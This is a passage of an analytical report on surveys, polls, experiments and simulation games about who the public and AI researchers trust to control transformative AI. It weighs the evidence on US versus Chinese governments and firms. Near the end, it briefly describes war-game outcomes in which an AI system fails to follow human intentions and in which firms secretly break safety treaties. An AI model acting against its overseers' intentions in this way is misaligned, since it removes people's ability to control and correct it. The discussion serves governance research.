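| Western firms | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.55 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Chinese firms | 0.59 | 0.46 | 1.30 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.30 |

US-educated and China-educated researchers both rated Western firms highest, but they disagreed about the other three candidates. The US government was a close second for US-educated researchers and last for China-educated ones. China-educated researchers were more favourable to the Chinese government than US-educated researchers were, but they still preferred Western firms to Chinese ones. They rated Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Apple and DeepMind above every Chinese firm on the list, though DeepMind's lead over Tencent was only 0.01 and only nine of them rated DeepMind.

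US-educated researchers trusted Chinese firms somewhat more than the Chinese government. China-educated researchers trusted the two equally on average, but they trusted Tencent much more than Baidu.

More generous scoring by China-educated researchers can't fully explain the split. They rated all seven Western firms higher than US-educated researchers did, by about 0.4 points on average, but rated the US government and the US military lower.

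Researchers from other parts of the world are closer to the outsiders whose objections appeared in the last section. Those with a first degree from Europe gave the US government an average of 0.87 and the Chinese government 0.25. The averages for Asia were 0.99 and 0.61, but these include people educated in China. Without them, the averages are roughly 0.98 and 0.19. Researchers educated elsewhere in Asia thus seem to have trusted the Chinese government about as little as Europeans and Americans did, so the survey doesn't support a simple division between Asia and the West. It suggests that outsiders in this profession preferred the US government but didn't trust it much.

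The overall averages also depend on who attends these conferences. Of the 115 people who rated the Chinese government, only 14 had a first degree from China. If the average had included only US-educated and China-educated researchers, with each group weighted equally, the Chinese government would have scored 0.72 instead of 0.38, against 1.04 for the US government.

### How much such small groups can show

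The ratings of the two governments by first degree come from groups of 14 to 27 people. Zhang and colleagues report a standard error for each average, which measures how much it would typically vary if they had happened to reach different researchers of the same kind. For the China-educated group, the standard error is 0.16 for the Chinese government and 0.19 for the US government. If we treat the two averages as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is

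$$(1.30-1.00) \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.16^2+0.19^2} = 0.30 \pm 0.49,$$

or from −0.19 to 0.79. This range includes zero, so the survey can't establish that China-educated researchers trusted the Chinese government more than the American one. They may have trusted the two equally, or the American one slightly more.

The difference between the groups is much more certain. China-educated researchers rated the Chinese government 1.16 points higher than US-educated researchers did, and the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.8 to 1.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. This suggests that only one group saw a wide gap between the two governments.

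It is harder to say why. Where researchers took their first degree doesn't establish their nationality, and many of the China-educated researchers had left China. They gave 31 ratings of the two militaries. Only 10 of all the military ratings came from people working in China, so at least 21 of those 31 came from people working in the United States. Emigrants may think better or worse of the Chinese government than the colleagues who stayed. They may also know more about how it works than Americans do, or feel more loyal to it.

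Some respondents may not have felt free to answer honestly. Zhang and colleagues promised them privacy and withheld the individual answers, because the profession is small enough that readers could identify people. A researcher with family in China might still have hesitated to give the Chinese government a zero. If many did, the true gap between the groups was smaller than the published one, but we can't tell from the averages how many did.

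Zhang and colleagues replaced "don't know" and blank answers with the overall average. This probably has the opposite effect, because it tends to make groups look more alike than they are.

The question also limits what the results can show. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure whether respondents expected an organisation to act with integrity and good intentions, and told them to assume it had the power to shape AI. They didn't ask who should control AGI or who would be most likely to keep it safe. The ratings therefore reflect what respondents thought a controller would want more than how careful they expected it to be.

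"The public" is also ambiguous, because American and Chinese respondents might each have thought of their own country's public. Both could then be right about whom their government would serve.

In 2019, researchers also rated reducing the risks of US-China competition as the least important of 13 problems that firms and governments might manage over the next decade. It scored 1.77 on the same scale of 0 to 3, while most of the others scored around 2.5. China-educated researchers gave it 2.26 and US-educated ones 1.90, though that difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have taken the risks seriously but doubted that firms and governments could reduce them.

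### Surveys from 2023 and 2024

Later surveys of experts covered regulation or American institutions, so they don't update the ratings of the Chinese candidates, but they show whether the preference for international bodies has lasted.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 AI experts from around the world and 396 registered US voters. Respondents had to choose who should manage most of the risks from advanced AI: the companies developing it, national governments, or a third group made up of treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. More than half of each sample chose the third group. About 15% of experts and 26% of voters chose companies, so at most about 35% of experts and 24% of voters chose national governments.

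This agrees with the high marks that researchers gave international bodies in 2019, but the question was more about who should regulate AI than who should own it. The third option also combined bodies with very different powers, since a treaty can bind a state but a charity can't. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts, only 1.5% of whom completed the survey, and acknowledge that unusually worried or relaxed people may have been more likely to reply.

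American professors gave a more national answer a few months earlier. Axios' *Exclusive survey* reports the views of 213 computer scientists at leading US universities in July and August 2023. Asked who should regulate AI, 57% chose some part of the US government (37% a federal agency, 16% Congress and 4% the White House), 22% a global organisation or treaty, and 3% the private sector. The two surveys are compatible, since Axios surveyed only people working in the United States, who might well think first of their own government, while the other survey reached experts worldwide.

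The professors had little trust in individual leaders either. When Axios and its partners asked whom they trusted to deal with AI, President Biden came first with 9%, just ahead of Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Mark Zuckerberg got 2% and Donald Trump 1%. This low trust matters if the rules of the firm or government controlling AI might not restrain its leader, as Forethought fears.

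The largest of the later surveys suggests that an expert's employer matters as well as their education. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 US-based experts between August and October 2024. Of these, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

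University and industry experts had similar levels of confidence in the government, but 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked for private companies. University experts therefore tended to distrust companies slightly more than the government, while industry experts clearly distrusted the government more. The comparison between companies and the government is loose because one question was about regulating AI and the other about building and using it.

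McClain and colleagues can't tell whether working for a firm makes people trust firms or whether people who distrust firms stay at universities. Either way, the level of trust in firms that a survey finds depends on where its respondents work. University researchers were over-represented among the 2019 respondents, so that survey may have understated the whole profession's trust in the companies.

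## What the public says, in polls and in experiments

Most people can't refuse to work for a firm or government that controls transformative AI, as AI researchers can, but they can vote, stop buying a firm's products and make a new law easier or harder to enforce. Pollsters often ask Americans how they feel about AI companies and regulation, but seldom ask who should run the most capable systems.

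Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, come closest to asking the public who should control AI. In March and April 2025 they surveyed 2,000 US adults through RAND, an American research organisation, and asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

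"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

The question was about running AI, but Sargent and colleagues mostly treat the answers as views about oversight. Someone who wanted a firm to run the system under strict government rules could only answer "private firms", which then counts as support for private oversight. The answers also reveal little about attitudes to Chinese control, because "a foreign government" could mean China or Germany, and "private firms" could be of any nationality.

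### Fear of China and the wish for monitoring

Respondents also gave three ratings out of 10. Seventy-two percent gave at least a 6 to the importance of US leadership in AI, and 72% gave at least a 6 to their concern about China becoming the leader. Seventy-eight percent gave at least a 6 to the importance of monitoring the most capable systems, but that question described the overseer as "a responsible entity", which few people would object to.

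Sargent and colleagues then used a regression to relate these ratings to the choice of controller. For each option, it estimates how the odds of choosing that option over "none of the above" change when one rating rises by a point and the other ratings, age group, income and sex stay the same. If the coefficient is $b$, each extra point multiplies the odds by $e^b$. The coefficient linking concern about China to choosing the US government is 0.135, so each extra point of concern multiplies those odds by about 1.14.

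The table converts the main coefficients in this way. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Option, compared with "none of the above" | One more point of concern about Chinese leadership | One more point for the importance of US leadership | One more point for the importance of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 1.14* | 1.26* | 1.12* |
| Private firms | 1.11* | 1.19* | 0.91* |
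| Public-private partnership | 1.04 | 1.28* | 1.02 |
| Multinational partnership | 0.96 | 1.18* | 1.23* |
| A foreign government | 1.12 | 1.27* | 0.69* |
| No oversight necessary | 1.00 | 1.31* | 0.73* |

Small multipliers compound over several points. Suppose that among people who rate their concern about China at 5, one chooses the US government for every four who choose "none". Among otherwise similar people who rate it at 10, the model predicts that about one will choose the US government for every two who choose "none", because $e^{5 \times 0.135}$ is about 1.96.

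By the same figures, an extra point of concern about China multiplies the odds of choosing the US government over private firms by only about 1.03 (1.14 divided by 1.11), while an extra point for monitoring multiplies them by about 1.23. So Americans who fear Chinese leadership lean towards both the US government and private firms, but this fear hardly predicts which of the two they prefer, and their views on monitoring predict it much better.

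These are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show that fear of China causes anyone's choice. RAND's companion report, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China. It concluded that the worry reflects general attitudes to China.

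### Whether "none of the above" means no opinion

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above", the most common answer, as coming from people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one. If that interpretation is wrong, the people who chose it may have been rejecting every controller on the list.

Their regression gives them some support. People who cared more about US leadership were more likely to choose every other option over "none", even "a foreign government". A more plausible explanation is that many people who ticked "none" cared little about the whole subject and gave low ratings throughout, since a wish for American leadership would be an odd reason to choose foreign control.

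An older survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, points the same way. Americans who chose "none of the above" or skipped items in a question about AI and related technologies tended to be inattentive, judging by how long they took over the survey. But that question had factual answers, so choosing "none" suggests a lack of effort, whereas someone can think hard about who should run advanced AI and still trust nobody on the list.

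The monitoring results suggest that some people chose "none" deliberately rather than out of indifference. People who gave more importance to monitoring were more likely to choose "none" over private firms. If "none" were the answer of people who didn't care, we would expect those who cared more about monitoring to choose it less often.

Other polls find a lot of distrust. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The figure was 26% among the quarter of respondents who knew most about what AI can do, so ignorance does not explain the distrust well.

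"None of the above" therefore probably combines people who have no view with people who reject all the candidates. A survey could separate them by offering "don't know" and "I wouldn't trust any of these" as different answers.

The partnerships lead overall, but their support also varies with income and sex. The regression can be used to compare a man whose household income is $100,000 or more with a woman whose household income is below $25,000, when both are of the same generation and gave the same three ratings. His odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none" are about 7.5 times hers, and his odds of choosing a multinational partnership are about three times hers. The regression shows no significant link between income or sex and choosing the US government. The partnerships thus appeal most to well-off people, and a politician who proposed one might find less enthusiasm among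 poorer voters than the overall result suggests.

### Trust that changes with the president

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in different institutions to develop and manage AI in the public interest (GovAI, 2019). Half had at least "a fair amount of confidence" in university researchers, and 49% had as much in the US military. Facebook came last. Respondents trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI, but on average they didn't have a fair amount of confidence in any institution.

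The public rated the military highly, but AI researchers gave it a low rating a year later. A project run by the armed forces might have pleased the public in 2018 while driving away people needed to build the system.

Views of technology companies have since become more negative. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of registered voters in June 2026 considered Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future, and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government. The 5-point lead could be due to chance in a sample of 1,002 people, but the 28-point swing since 2019 is too large for that. The question covers far more than AI, so anger about social media could account for part of the swing.

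Americans' confidence in the government hasn't grown, as the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows. Pew asked the same questions in 2024 and in February 2026. The table gives the share of US adults with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | All, 2024 | All, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
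|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The overall figures moved by 5 points at most, while Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by 9. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, so many people were probably judging the president's party when they judged "the government". Pew's figures don't show why people changed their minds, but a change in the quality of federal agencies wouldn't explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions.

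People respond strongly when a poll question names the president's administration. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) found that 39% of 1,800 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 said they did not trust the Trump administration at all to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and another 16% trusted it "not a lot". Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology firms.

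Views of individual firms have become partisan too. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. Companies with smaller partisan gaps generally scored better overall. Anthropic, one of these companies, ranked 15th of the 100 most visible brands.

This makes polls an uncertain basis for a lasting transfer of control. A Democrat who wanted the government to run AI in 2024 might have wanted the opposite two years later, and nationalisation would be hard to undo after each election.

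### Public ownership and public control

Few pollsters have asked about nationalisation. The closest question is about Senator Sanders's plan to give a public fund half the shares in the biggest AI companies. The survey firm Verasight (2026) asked 1,690 adults about this transfer in June 2026. Sixty-nine percent supported it, and 64% did when the question mentioned Sanders.

The same people were far less keen to rely on the government's judgement. Only 30% trusted the US government more than prominent developers such as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe to release, though some of the other 70% may have trusted both equally or neither. Forty-nine percent wanted the government rather than the companies to have the final say on safety standards, yet 81% would let the government block a risky system.

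These answers are compatible. A public fund could pay people without running anything, and a veto gives much less power than running a laboratory. Support for taking half the shares is therefore weak evidence of support for state control. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) lists several objections to the plan, including property rights and a loss of investment, which might have changed some answers if respondents had heard them. The word "now" in the headline implies that opinion has changed, which a single poll can't show.

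When the options include scientists, many people prefer them to both governments and companies. The Future of Life Institute asked US adults who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies close behind, followed by independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's summary, reports that about half favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation.

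The 15% of respondents who knew least about current AI, by the institute's measure, put technology companies first, while those who knew most put international scientific organisations first. But people who worked in technology, used AI often or described themselves as experts were also more open to company control.

Among the best-informed respondents, 75% saw the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI as a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of the least-informed. The best-informed respondents were also older and more likely to have gone to college, so knowledge alone may not explain the difference. The poll also does not show how a scientific organisation would pay for or defend the data centres.

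### An experiment in seven countries

Most poll questions present one issue at a time, so people don't have to give up anything they want. In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people complete proposals whose features vary at random, then use their choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

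The experiment had four steps:

1. Respondents read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare.
2. They saw two proposals for regulating AI in that area. Each would strengthen either safety or innovation, would come from either government authorities or technology firms, and would apply either nationally or internationally. A computer picked these features at random.
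3. They chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7.
4. They repeated this until they had judged three pairs for each area, or nine in all.

Government proposals were just as likely as firms' proposals to favour safety or to be international, so if people chose government proposals more often, it must be because they came from a government.

People seem to care much more about what AI rules are for than about who writes them. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They preferred government proposals to firms' proposals by only about 3 points, and international proposals to national ones by a similar margin.

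These gaps are smaller than they would be in a direct contest, because in about three of every seven pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. Matching pairs shrink the gaps for the other features too. Without them, the safety proposal would win about 60% of the time and the government proposal about 53%, which is still a weak preference for government.

The preference may also have come partly from the experiment. It was 4 points stronger in the second area people considered, and 3 points stronger in the third, than in the first. If it averaged 3 points across all three areas, it was under 1 point in the first. People seem to have hardly cared who wrote the rules until they had read about and judged several proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the order of the areas, so the subject of the first one can't explain this. Fatigue or the repeated descriptions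 of AI's risks might explain it.

The preferences differed by country:

| Country | Aim of the rules | Who writes them | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| China | No clear preference | Government, most strongly | National |
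| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |

People in the two leading AI powers were the least interested in international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where opinions also follow a country's competitive position. They suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to private rules because people look for alternatives when the state is less able to govern a complex technology.

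People's views also depended on what the AI was used for. They had no clear preference between governments and firms for rules about the workplace, but favoured governments for policing and warfare. A person might therefore want different controllers for different uses of the same system.

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, in which they had to ignore a question about where they got their news and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". In India, 53% failed. Excluding these people made the preferences slightly stronger, so carelessness doesn't explain the main results. The online panels also included too few people with little education, particularly in Britain, India and South Africa, so Lundgren and Tallberg gave those people's answers more weight.

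The experiment's biggest limitation for the question of control is that it varied who develops regulation, but not who owns or operates AGI. The proposals also didn't name any country's government, so a Brazilian's answers reveal little about whether she would accept an AGI controlled from Washington or Beijing.

### What people in China say

The Chinese results are still useful, because public opinion on AI in China rarely features in the American debate. Respondents in China had a stronger preference for government rules than those in any other country. They also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7, though the British average of 5.54 was almost the same. Chinese respondents were the only group to prefer national rules to international ones, even though their government campaigns for a global AI organisation.

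An older survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), also found high confidence in the Chinese government. In China, 86% of people were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 70% in India, 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. Chinese citizens may therefore find control by their government more acceptable than Western critics expect.

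These results call for caution, first because some people in China may hesitate to criticise the government to a pollster. This is less of a problem for the experiment than for the KPMG question, because the experiment asked people to choose between hypothetical proposals and never asked them to rate the government. Second, censorship would affect both results, since people who rarely hear about official failures have less reason to lose confidence.

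### How the wording changes the answer

A small change in the options a poll offers can turn a minority into a majority. The clearest American examples come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours a cautious approach to AI. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join.

Support for a ban depended on the alternative respondents were offered, so advocates and opponents could each accurately cite one of the institute's figures. When the alternative was data centres without AI-specific rules, 57% chose a ban on local data centres. Support fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements. The change was even larger for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which 63% supported over no regulation but 21% supported over mandatory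 safety standards.

The options were not equally attractive either. The option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option for no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. It isn't surprising that standards won by 78% to 8%.

Across eight ways of asking, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute takes this as evidence that opinion is solid. A majority did favor oversight every time, but the 19-point range means that no single percentage measures how much the public wants it.

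Comparisons between government and firms are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll in which respondents could assign a great deal of responsibility to both, and slightly more respondents assigned it to the technology industry than to government. The table shows this result alongside others from 2026.

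| What people judged | Government | Firms | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is the greater threat to the country | 47% | 52% | Fox News, June |
| Little or no confidence in its handling of AI | 67% | 59% | Pew Research Center, February |
| Should have a great deal of responsibility | 51% | 54% | Fox News, May |
| Should lead on safety standards, if people must choose one | 62% | 24% | AI Policy Institute, June |

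The government is the clear favorite when people must choose who leads on standards, even though more people lack confidence in it than in companies. Many people apparently think even an untrustworthy government would regulate AI better than companies would regulate themselves. One voter made this argument to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), saying that companies left to regulate themselves had largely served their own interests. In that October poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, nearly seven in ten said the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to the companies, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats.

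The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences negligible because Democrats and Republicans were usually within 6 points of each other on its main safety questions. Pew's large partisan gap is consistent with this, since people in both parties want safety standards but disagree about whether the present government can be trusted to handle them.

Support also falls when a question mentions a drawback. Fathom's *AI Governance* found that 83% of Americans wanted to slow the development of AGI until the risks were better understood. When the question added international coordination to manage the slowdown, opinion divided almost evenly. Support fell further when respondents were told that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions. This qualifies the popularity of multinational partnerships in the RAND survey, where respondents could choose one without being told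 that their country might be outvoted.

### What polls can settle

Polls are good evidence about which arrangements the public would resist. One is letting American companies regulate themselves, which loses in polls whenever the alternative is a clear government role. A controller that needs voters or customers has reason to care about this resistance, but one with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore it.

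Polls can't show which controller would be most careful. Respondents have never seen a transformative AI system, and they know less than researchers about what happens inside laboratories or security agencies. Their answers are mainly evidence about the outcome values $B$ and $U$ in the scoring formula, and only weak evidence about the safety term $s$.

No poll described here asked people to rank all four candidates, and most of the polls covered only Americans. People in countries without a leading AI company have had little chance to say which foreign controller they would find least bad.

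General attitudes may also be a poor guide to particular disputes, because people who want the government to regulate companies may still want a company to refuse a government demand. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Nearly half sided with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and more supported than opposed letting companies limit military use of their technology.

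People's behavior can also differ from what they tell pollsters. RAND points out that after its release in January 2025, the Chinese firm DeepSeek's chat app became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores. A third of American adults also reported using TikTok, despite repeated calls to shut it down on national security grounds. Some of these users may be among the minority who don't worry about Chinese leadership in AI. Even so, the concern Americans express about China in surveys is a poor predictor of whose AI they will use.

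## What happens in simulation games

In a simulation game, people play the governments and firms that might control transformative AI, and unlike poll respondents, they have to deal with one another's reactions to their choices. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. They ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024.

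### How Intelligence Rising works

Players form teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the others play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though games at conferences had 20 to 60.

Each turn has four steps:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team picks two policy actions and divides its research effort among the available technologies. A policy action can be almost anything, from passing a law to hacking a rival, and a team can keep its choices secret.
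3. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen.
4. A facilitator decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget, "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power".

Research leads to systems that would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys one, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but they can all lose together.

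The organisers asked facilitators to record the main events of each game on a form afterwards, but they have forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators reread their own forms, and each listed the patterns they had noticed. A fourth author, who had not run any games, helped them group the patterns. The findings therefore come from three people's memories, which is why the paper uses phrases such as "most games" and "a large minority" instead of exact counts.

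### Who ended up in control

In most games, governments started by racing through companies, funding them, buying their services or forming public-private partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, the two states competed directly. This often required some form of nationalisation, because the companies were ahead in research.

Full nationalisation was rarer in the United States than in China, and American players typically tried it only late in the game. They might instead take a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division or set up a partnership with a firm to build and deploy the system. Such a partnership could leave the firm running the system while the state kept its armed forces and the legal power to overrule the firm.

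The Chinese government and its company behaved almost like a single team. Their players spent most turns planning together at one table, without being told to. American firms usually sided with their government too, but often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. They also deceived their government much more often than Chinese firms deceived theirs. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then secretly continues. Rigorous audits might catch this, but players rarely made them a priority.

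Controlling the leading laboratory often didn't determine who got the technology. Several teams frequently reached the most advanced systems on the final turn. Sometimes one side led in research and the other in hacking, so the second could steal what the first had built. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think secret gains in cyber power were more destabilising than a visible military build-up.

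Sharing control was difficult as well. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. This is a warning for multinational projects, though many of the agreements were made hastily near the end of the game. Good outcomes were most likely when players built trust over years and agreed on strict verification.

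When both governments largely left the firms alone, Western companies were more likely to win the race, but they often neglected safety. China sometimes responded with force.

### Why the Chinese side did better on safety

Players representing China reached safe systems more often, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues link this to how easily China could nationalise its firms. The rules, facilitators and players could all have contributed to the result. If the same pattern held outside the game, it would be a strong argument for state control, and perhaps for Chinese control.

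The rules made nationalisation harder for the American government. Its attempts had to pass extra checks, such as one representing opposition in Congress or one representing a legal challenge by the company. Let $a$ be the share of games in which a government tries to nationalise a firm, and $r$ the chance that an attempt succeeds under the rules. The share of games that end in nationalisation is then

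$$f = a \times r.$$

Suppose each government tries to nationalise in half of its games. If Chinese attempts always succeed, while American ones must pass two checks, each with a 50% chance of success, China nationalises in 50% of games and the United States in 12.5%. In this invented example, the rules alone create a fourfold difference between players who behave identically. American players who expected to fail would also try less often, widening the gap.

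The checks are a reasonable guess about American politics. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that a government can override a firm without owning it, so a government that struggles to nationalise firms could still control them.

The safety rule also favours mergers. When several teams deploy advanced systems, each rolls separately for safety, and the game ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one system, 64% with two and about 51% with three. The standard line-up included one Chinese company, so nationalising it left China with a single project. At least some games had two competing American companies. Merging their projects would help just as much under this rule, so the advantage comes from having fewer projects, regardless of who owns them.

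Rolling separately for each project probably exaggerates this advantage. If alignment is hard for a reason that affects every laboratory, their systems will tend to succeed or fail together, and merging two projects will reduce risk less than it does in the game.

The facilitators also had a lot of influence. All three helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper about it. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, both openly and unintentionally. They ruled differently on nationalisation and on the safety of an advanced system. Because they regularly exchanged lessons from their games, their recollections are not independent.

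The players' assumptions may matter most. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the players by location and expertise, not nationality, so some may have been Chinese. But none of the in-person games took place in mainland China. Twenty-one were in Britain, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight games were online. Most groups came through word of mouth, and many players already had an interest in AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, though these people were not necessarily experts on Chinese politics.

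A British student who has read that Chinese firms obey the state will probably play a Chinese firm that way. The facilitator may then record obedience as a pattern of the game, when the student had assumed it beforehand. The players who shared a table without being asked to were probably acting on such an assumption. Showing whether Chinese firms are really that obedient would take evidence about the firms themselves.

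"Safe" also has a narrow meaning in this result. The result bears on $s$ in the scoring formula, the chance that the controller keeps its system safe. A successful roll doesn't show whether anyone could restrain the Chinese government afterwards, or what that government would do with the system.

### Exercises for American officials

RAND's exercises cover only the American government's side. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI puts its total at hundreds of simulations.

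These players are often closer to real decisions than those in Intelligence Rising. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants in total, drawn from senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. The scenario was a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

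*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the RAND scenario most relevant to control, which was played six times. Players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. On the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

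The exercise ends with the players advising the president, so nobody wins the race or ends up in control. The players stressed the need for a framework in which the government and AI companies could work together. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Such help would strengthen the firm and leave it running the system, though a government could attach conditions.

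The firm also knew more than the officials, who had to judge its claim to have AGI while it was asking them for support. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. A government that can't would find it hard to set useful conditions.

Players who saw the same scenario gave different advice because they made different assumptions. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Believing that the winner matters a great deal made these players less supportive of some checks on their own government. Predd and colleagues had no Chinese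 team to react to this advice.

### Games that start with a firm in the lead

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, lets its games continue past the invention of AGI. According to its *About Us* page, it has developed and run more than 30 versions of a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three firms that could themselves control transformative AI.

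Play begins in April 2027 of the project's fictional scenario, *AI 2027*. An American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, but who controls it varies. In some games, the governments fail to act and give up power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, invasions of Taiwan in some and a world war in a few.

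The starting position partly determines who ends up in control. The game begins in April 2027, after a private firm has led the race without major government intervention and its security has failed. The AI Futures Project chose this date because it considers later predictions much less reliable, and it thinks earlier intervention is unlikely. Games that began with a national project or a working international agreement might more often end with a different actor in control.

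The games also don't provide independent support for *AI 2027*, because the scenario drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises and later games start from it. If the early players all overlooked a way for a government to step in sooner, the scenario might omit it, and the later games would begin too late for anyone to try it.

### What a game can reveal

A single game can show that a plan has a weakness. If a team signs a treaty and secretly breaks it, people drafting a real treaty learn about a move they should guard against. An official who has two hours to answer a company's request for help may discover that nobody in the room can check the company's claims.

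Estimating the probability of the same move is much harder. In the formula $f = a \times r$, the designers choose $r$, or a facilitator makes it up during play. A game provides some evidence about $a$, but only for people like the players, who have a few hours to act and don't face prison, bankruptcy or war if they are wrong. Running more games with the same rules and similar players would measure $f$ more precisely, but $f$ would be no better an estimate of what real governments would do.

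Designers sometimes build the result into a game on purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set up their game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and companies outpaced governments in most games. Since the design already assumed that companies can outrun governments, the useful finding is how often players failed to act early.

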